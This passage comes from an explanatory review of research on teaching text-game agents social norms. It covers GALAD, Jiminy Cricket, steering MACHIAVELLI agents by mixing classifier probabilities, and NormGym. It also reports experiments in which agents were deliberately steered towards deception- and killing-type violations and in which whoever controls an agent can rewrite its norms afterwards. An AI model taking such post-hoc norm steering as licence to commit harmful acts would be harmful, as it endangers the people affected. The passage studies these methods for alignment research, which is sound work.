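Hendrycks and colleagues also compared policy shaping with a fixed penalty of 0.5 on the reward. With the same classifier, immorality was 2.15 with the penalty and 1.90 with policy shaping. This is better evidence for shaping than Al Nahian and colleagues had, although a larger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

### Advice before play begins

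*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used the same benchmark but took its moral judgements from Delphi. The paper's version of Delphi was trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, about 1,200 times the number of captions in the comic. It labels an action good, neutral or bad, whereas the comic has no neutral category.

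Delphi has 11 billion weights, too many to consult at every step of a long training run. The researchers therefore used it once, before the agent started playing. Their agent, called GALAD, also has a version of GPT-2 that proposes commands, which learns from transcripts of other games. Delphi read each command in the transcripts along with the two latest descriptions of the scene, and its verdict set how much that example counted:

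loss = λ × (1 − P(bad)) × ordinary loss

Here λ is a constant. If Delphi gives "stab the guard" a 90% chance of being bad, the example counts one-tenth as much as a harmless one. GPT-2 therefore learns to propose such commands less often, and the agent can't choose a command that GPT-2 doesn't propose. Peng and colleagues also weighted GPT-2's loss by a verdict, but their printed formula gave more weight to bad text than to acceptable text. This formula does the reverse, as gradient descent requires.

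GALAD's harm score was 1.26, 15% lower than the Jiminy Cricket agent's 1.48. (These scores ignore severity, so they differ from the earlier ones.) The 25% figure in the abstract is for harm per percentage point of the game completed. GALAD's completion was 3.76%, slightly above the next best agent's 3.62%, so the advice did not measurably lower its score.

That next best agent is arguably a fairer comparison for harm, because it had learned from the same transcripts as GALAD. It used the RoBERTa classifier during play and had a harm score of 2.16, and GALAD's score was 42% lower. But GALAD had both a stronger moral model and earlier advice, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

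Ammanabrolu and colleagues also checked the benchmark's labels by showing crowd workers 210 annotated moments, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers agreed with the good-or-bad label 67% of the time and with the full label, which includes severity, 24% of the time. The original annotators had followed fixed rules, under which breaking into a house is bad regardless of the story, while the crowd workers could take the story into account. Measured "harm" in these games is therefore a rough estimate.

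### Steering a finished agent

Both systems guide the agent while it is learning. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2026), instead steer an agent that has already learned to score points. They tested it on ten of the 134 text games in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, where the player chooses from a list of actions and each action has labels for offences such as deception, stealing and killing.

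Their classifiers are versions of ModernBERT, an updated BERT, with a separate one for each kind of offence. The training examples came from the benchmark's own training games, so this is a much easier kind of transfer than from a children's comic to a bank robbery. Each classifier reads the scene as well as the action. At each choice, the method mixes two sets of probabilities:

new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

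With α = 0 only the agent's probabilities count, and with α = 1 only the classifier's do. If the agent gives killing a 90% chance and the classifier gives it 2%, the combined chance at α = 0.5 is 46%. At this setting the classifier can't rule out any action, and one that the agent strongly favours keeps a chance of nearly half.

Mixing also interferes with the agent's choices when no action is objectionable. If none of four actions involves killing, the killing classifier should rate them about equally, giving each a probability of about 25%. With α = 0.5, half of the agent's decisions are then close to random. A cut-off like the one in Jiminy Cricket would leave the agent's choice unchanged in this case.

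The next table combines the main results with those in the extended version of *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*. Points are a percentage of the maximum, and violations are relative to random play.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained only for points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Penalised for harm during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Steered away from violations, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
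| Steered towards violations, α = 0.2 | 19.3 | 108 |
| Steered away from violations, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered away from violations, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 |
| Steered towards violations, α = 0.8 | 14.4 | 110 |

Mujtaba and colleagues highlight the agent with α = 0.5, whose violations fell by 62 points. It also lost 47% of its game score, or about 80% of its advantage over random play. The agent penalised during training cut violations by almost as much but lost only 7% of its score.

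The rows for agents steered *towards* violations are more worrying. The researchers ran these agents to show that the method works in both directions, but the agents still committed far fewer violations than the unsteered one. The classifiers' moral preferences can't explain that. More likely, mixing made the agents play more randomly, and random players commit fewer violations because they rarely find the offences that earn points.

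The classifiers had some effect of their own. Each steered agent targeted one kind of offence, while the table counts all ten. On the targeted offence alone, with α = 0.8, agents steered away from it scored 79 on average and agents steered towards it scored 139. Measuring the benefit properly would require comparing the steered agents with an agent whose choices were mixed with random ones to the same degree.

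False alarms probably made this worse. The classifiers' average accuracy was 88.8%, but their average F1 was only 0.24, because most offences are rare. The killing classifier's recall and F1 imply a precision of about 11%, so roughly eight of every nine actions it flagged involved no killing.

The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require retraining the agent, so a developer, or anyone else who controls the agent, can change the norms afterwards. When the agent that had been penalised during training was steered towards killing, its killing score rose from 102 to 163, about the same as for an agent that had never been penalised.

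### How the successors compare with the comic

| System | What the text model learned from | Where its advice enters | Effect on game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG-shaped | Comic captions | Multiplies the agent's logits | None in two games; about 40% of the maximum in Clerk World |
| Jiminy Cricket agent | Everyday moral scenarios | Lowers the value of flagged commands | Completion 3.68% to 3.64% |
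| GALAD | 1.7 million everyday judgements | Weights training examples before play | No measurable loss |
| Steered MACHIAVELLI agent (α = 0.5) | Labelled actions from similar games | Mixes with the finished agent's probabilities | 29.7 points to 15.6 |

The table can't show which source of norms is best, because the scores come from different games and none of the three later papers tested a comic-trained classifier. It does suggest that how a system applies the norms matters at least as much as where they come from. Jiminy Cricket's classifier was mediocre, but applying it with a simple cut-off barely lowered the game score, while the MACHIAVELLI classifiers had the most relevant training data and lowered the score the most.

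The later classifiers also had a narrower task, which was mostly to discourage harm, whereas Al Nahian and colleagues wanted their clerk to stop work and help customers. A cut-off on bad actions would not produce that behaviour, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer a kind action to a neutral one.

### Do language models still need the comic?

A current language model can judge a described act without fine-tuning. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested five models that accept text and images, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The stories covered five norms that would suit *Goofus and Gallant*: knocking before entering, not littering, queueing, being punctual and giving up a seat to an elderly person.

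Each norm had six short stories, in which a character followed or broke it and other people praised, scolded or ignored him. The researchers also turned each of the 30 stories into a four-panel comic. The models answered eight questions about each story and comic, such as what the norm was and whether anyone broke it. They averaged 95.3% on the stories and 83.6% on the comics. GPT-4o did best, with 98.8% and 92.5%.

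These scores slightly overstate how well the models did. Six of the eight questions were yes-or-no questions, and the design of the stories made "no" the right answer to 25 of every 36. Always answering "no" would therefore have scored 69% on those questions. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it wrote the stories and drew the comics, though it still came first on six comics drawn by another image generator. The hardest stories involved punishing bystanders for failing to punish an offender, which is much more complex than anything the comic-trained classifier had to recognise.

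These results came from new comics, so they don't measure performance on *Goofus and Gallant* itself. GPT-4o's annotations of the strip don't measure it either, because the prompt included whether each act followed or broke a norm. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving a current model the 1,387 captions without names or examples and comparing its answers with the strip's labels. BERT's 94% on held-out captions would be the baseline.

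Even without that test, a current model seems unlikely to need the comic to learn that littering is rude. The comic probably helped BERT mainly by showing which distinction the researchers wanted, and a language model can get that from the question in its prompt.

Training text may help models follow norms as well as recognise them. Researchers reported in 2026 that pretraining models on text about well-behaved AI changed the models' own behaviour.

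### Norms that nobody has written down

Familiar manners are easy for a model trained on much of the internet. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested norms that a model could not already know. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where five to nine other agents follow a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as queuing in a zigzag. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks the rule. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule and must then finish new tasks without breaking it.

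Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7% for completing the tasks, so the tasks themselves were not the obstacle. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%. People reached 88%, but that figure uses the best result for each norm, so a typical participant would have done worse.

The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but gave up the belief only after receiving a penalty itself. The claim in the paper's introduction that models "fail" to learn from others' violations and compliance is too strong for violations, which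 did improve the models' beliefs somewhat.

The comic also teaches through other people's conduct. The reader watches Goofus break a norm and Gallant follow it, and nobody corrects the reader. NormGym suggests that current models learn poorly this way, but its compliant moves have no labels, and many possible rules would permit each one. The strip labels both acts and shows them in the same situation. Putting a labelled violation beside a labelled alternative might work much better, and one could test this by giving the newcomer a few such pairs for each hidden rule.

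Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model with 4 billion weights and tested it on norms it had not seen. One version learned only to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm, which is essentially what a normative classifier does, and its success rate stayed at zero. Another version learned both to judge moves and to choose permitted ones, and it succeeded 13.7% of the time. The percentages fit a total of 51 tests, so this was about seven successes. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that training a model to judge others' behavior doesn't by itself teach it to follow norms.

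### What a small classifier still offers

The smaller BERT has about one-hundredth as many weights as Delphi, so it takes little enough compute for a game-playing agent to run it at every step. But developers no longer need to train on the comic to get a small classifier. GALAD used its large model only to prepare the training data, and a developer could likewise have a large model label thousands of examples and then train a small classifier on them. That classifier would inherit the large model's mistakes, but its training data would cover far more situations than the comic does.

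The comic's more distinctive advantage as training data is that it is a known source and small enough to inspect. At ten seconds each, a person could check all 1,387 captions in about four hours. Checking Delphi's 1.7 million judgements at the same rate would take about 4,700 hours, more than two years of full-time work. Someone who objects to a norm in the strip can find the caption, change its label and retrain the model in minutes.

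Inspecting the labels doesn't reveal how the classifier will use them, though. A reader of a comic about manners would not expect a classifier trained on it to favour making fun of others, or to score a walk north below a shooting. BERT's pretraining text is no easier to inspect than Delphi's data. A language model can at least generate an explanation of its verdict, although the explanation may not reflect how the model reached that verdict.

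A small classifier still makes sense for a narrow job with a stable set of actions, especially if the operator has to show whose norms it applies. But the operator would do better to label a few hundred examples from that job, since a similar number greatly improved BERT's results on science fiction. If the norm is simple enough to put into words, it may be even easier to give a language model the rule.
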